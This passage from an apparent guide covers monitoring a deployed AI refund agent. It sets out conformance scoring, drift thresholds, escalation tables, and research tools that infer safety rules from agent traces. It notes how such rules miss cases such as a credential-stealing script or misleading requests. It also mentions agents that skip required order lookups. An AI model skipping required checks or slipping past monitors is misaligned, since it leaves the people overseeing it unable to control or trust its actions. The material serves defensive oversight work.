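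When a run ends, the same software checks that the agent paid or escalated every case as the rule requires. The shop should score each finished run separately for usefulness and conformance, a distinction drawn in *Soteria* (2026). A run is useful if it achieves the intended result, such as the correct refund, and conformant if it satisfies every specification and every tool's preconditions. If the agent pays the right amount without looking up the order, the run is useful but not conformant. The reverse is true if the agent follows every rule but gives up when the payment service is down. A single pass rate would not distinguish between these two problems.

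The saved requests fall into five groups: ordinary cases, discount orders, late requests, expensive items and conversations in which another model has already promised something. The shop needs 88 runs per group on each side to catch a fall from 98% to 80% in any one group, if it tests each group at the 1% level to allow for five tests. Ninety different requests per group, 450 in all, would be enough.

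The agent runs the full set once a month and after any change on Kindlmann's list: the model version, provider, system prompt, tool descriptions, set of tools, routing policy or memory policy. The shop should add the control code to that list, since a new release can raise the agent's costs by half even when the model stays the same. A change in the rented model's token probabilities is also a reason to run the set early. A few saved conversations should include an idle hour, because faults that depend on time don't show up when the clock is frozen.

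Each night, the agent also runs 50 of the saved requests, and the shop checks the results only against the rules. If a new fault affects 10% of runs at random, it has a 99% chance of showing up on the first night. A fault that affects 1% of runs has a 39% chance of showing up on the first night and a 92% chance within five nights.

Kindlmann's four kinds of drift make a useful checklist for the monthly comparison. The limits below are examples. An alert also requires a difference larger than natural variation.

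| Kind of drift | What the shop compares | Smallest change worth an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Lookups before the first reply, escalations in each group | 5 points |
| Behavioural, payments | Median amount paid on each saved request over repeated runs | Any change |
| Semantic | Whether replies still explain the decision and say when the money will arrive | 10 points |
| Operational | Tokens and seconds per run | 20% |
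| Protocol | Fields and number formats in the summary for the accounting program | Any change |

Kindlmann also recommends repeated runs because an agent's average quality can stay the same while its behaviour becomes less stable. The refund agent, for example, might refund a borderline case on some days and escalate it on others.

The specification result and the comparison together decide what happens next.

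| Specification | Comparison | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | No alert | Continue. Support staff read 60 random live traces a month, looking for problems that neither check covers | Support manager |
| Pass | Alert | Hold any release in progress. Read the changed traces, then accept the change, reject it or write a new rule | Policy owner |
| Fail | No alert | Treat it as an old fault. Send the affected kind of case to people, repair the agent and mark the bad traces in the baseline | Policy owner, with an engineer for the repair |
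| Fail | Alert | Return to the last approved version at once, then find the cause. If that version fails too, send the cases to people | Engineer on duty for the return, policy owner for any new release |

The engineer can restore an approved version without asking anyone because waiting costs money and the policy owner has already accepted that version. New behaviour needs the policy owner's re-approval. Under the framework for regulated software, developers, independent testers and experts in the field likewise have separate roles, and each threshold should be tied to an action such as blocking a release. Without such actions, according to the framework, even well-designed tests may change nothing.

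The payment rules can block a call outright, but a detector's alerts about suspected hijacks should instead go to a queue that people have time to read, because at realistic attack rates most of these alerts will be false.

Many organisations haven't settled these questions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects problems from three workshops held in spring 2025 and from 87 papers. It lists how to set baselines and "deviation thresholds" as a gap, and includes drift detection and the shortage of reliable correct answers among the obstacles. Workshop participants also asked who should monitor, how often, and who may act on a finding. One said the plan for responding to an anomaly was unclear.

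The report raises these questions but doesn't answer them, so it gives owners no recommended threshold. Its passage on baselines relies on a few participants' remarks, which show that some practitioners find baselines difficult but not how common this is.

Rao and colleagues also sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The refund monitor reveals little about human factors, such as whether customers understand the decisions they receive. Complaints can provide some of this information if interpreted carefully. One workshop participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, so a rise in complaints is more informative than the average survey score.

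### Turning reviewed differences into rules

When the policy owner rejects a difference, the shop can often add a rule to the specification that catches the problem directly. Suppose the share of traces with a lookup before the first reply has fallen from 98% to 80%, and the policy owner decides that this is unsafe. Before enforcing "look up the order before the first reply", the shop should check the rule against its 500 accepted traces, ten of which break it. If the customers in those ten only asked about opening hours, the rule is too broad, and the shop should require a lookup only before a reply that states a decision.

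*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this process. It starts from rules that experts wrote and traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Each rule combines predicates, which are small true-or-false tests of an event, such as whether it deletes a file. The software finds traces where the rules and labels disagree, and a logic solver looks for predicates that separate the missed unsafe traces from the false alarms. The software then tries edits to the rules, such as adding an exception or a new branch, and keeps the best one.

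In the worked example, the first rule flags every network call, including those from nine harmless scripts that fetch packages. The software adds an exception for package managers. The rule still misses a script that steals credentials, because that script reaches the network in a way the network-call predicate doesn't cover. The software therefore adds a branch that flags any trace in which the agent reads credentials and contacts an outside host.

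| Agent | Rules | False alarms | Unsafe traces missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | Experts' rules | 31 | 1 |
| Code execution | After revision | 2 | 0 |
| Household robot | Experts' rules | 0 | 35 |
| Household robot | After revision | 4 | 3 |

These are large improvements, but the test was probably too easy. A language model wrote the safe code traces, and its prompts told it to avoid triggering security predicates, which make up the rules. Ma and colleagues also say they tested the rules on separate traces from the ones they used to revise them, but the household results count all 52 unsafe traces in that data set, so the two sets seem to overlap.

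The labels matter at least as much as the search. Ma and colleagues suggest collecting them from people who approve or reject an agent's borderline actions during normal work. If the shop's staff approve 210-dollar refunds out of kindness, the software would propose a looser limit. The policy owner may want that limit, but should choose it deliberately rather than let it result from approvals by lenient or tired reviewers.

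### Extracting rules from accepted traces

An owner can also look for rules in behaviour that nobody has complained about. Software engineers did this with ordinary programs long before language models. *Hybrid Mechanical and Agentic Specification Inference* (2026) recounts how Daikon used program traces to learn likely invariants, which are properties that held in every traced run. A related tool, Houdini, started from candidate properties and kept those that a verifier could not refute. *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes that such tools often produce trivial results, for example that a list of numbers exists. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a rule that every refund is above zero.

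*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a close counterpart for agents. The researchers recorded 60 normal runs each of a research assistant and an IT-support tool. Their software builds a graph of which tool followed which and permits only the paths that appear in the recordings. It also groups similar tool inputs, turns each group into a text pattern, and uses the recorded values to set limits on features such as length and processing time.

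Abaev and colleagues then tested AgentGuardian on 80 legitimate requests and 20 misleading ones. It caught 18 of the misleading requests and wrongly rejected 8 of the legitimate ones. It stopped another 6 legitimate requests because the model had invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools. The researchers reasonably count those 6 separately. With only 20 misleading requests, the 95% interval for the share AgentGuardian misses runs from about 1% to 32%.

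One learned policy shows why people have to review the results. It lets the research assistant read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, apparently because nobody used the assistant earlier or later during the recording. Its file pattern is meant to limit the agent to two folders, but as printed it also matches any path without spaces, so it would admit almost every text file. A reviewer who tried one late-evening request and one forbidden file would have found that the time limit is too strict and the file pattern too loose.

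More recordings make it less likely that a rule is too strict. A pattern that held in all 60 runs could still fail in up to 4.9% of legitimate runs, at 95% confidence. If it held in all 500 of the shop's accepted traces, the limit would drop to 0.6%, but a shop with 10,000 runs a month could still block up to 60 legitimate ones. It therefore makes sense for a new rule to only report violations for a few weeks before it blocks anything. Extra recordings don't help, however, if the recorded behaviour was wrong. Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happened during recording, which an owner who reuses old traces can't assume.

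Other tools draw on what people wrote. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and current task, then checks the trace against them. One such rule is that the agent must verify a customer's identity before changing an account. The model may extract only rules the text states directly and must return nothing if there are none. *Contract2Tool* (2026) uses both a tool's documentation and execution traces to infer what must be true before the tool runs and what the tool changes.

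Rules drawn from instructions miss any requirement that nobody wrote down. Extracting rules from traces can turn an unnoticed fault into a rule. An owner can learn from conflicts between the two sets of rules. For example, the refund agent's written cap contradicts the list-price rule that a program would extract from the March traces. The shop could also have found the discount fault without an extraction tool by checking the 500 traces against its written rule before accepting them, since 35 would have failed.
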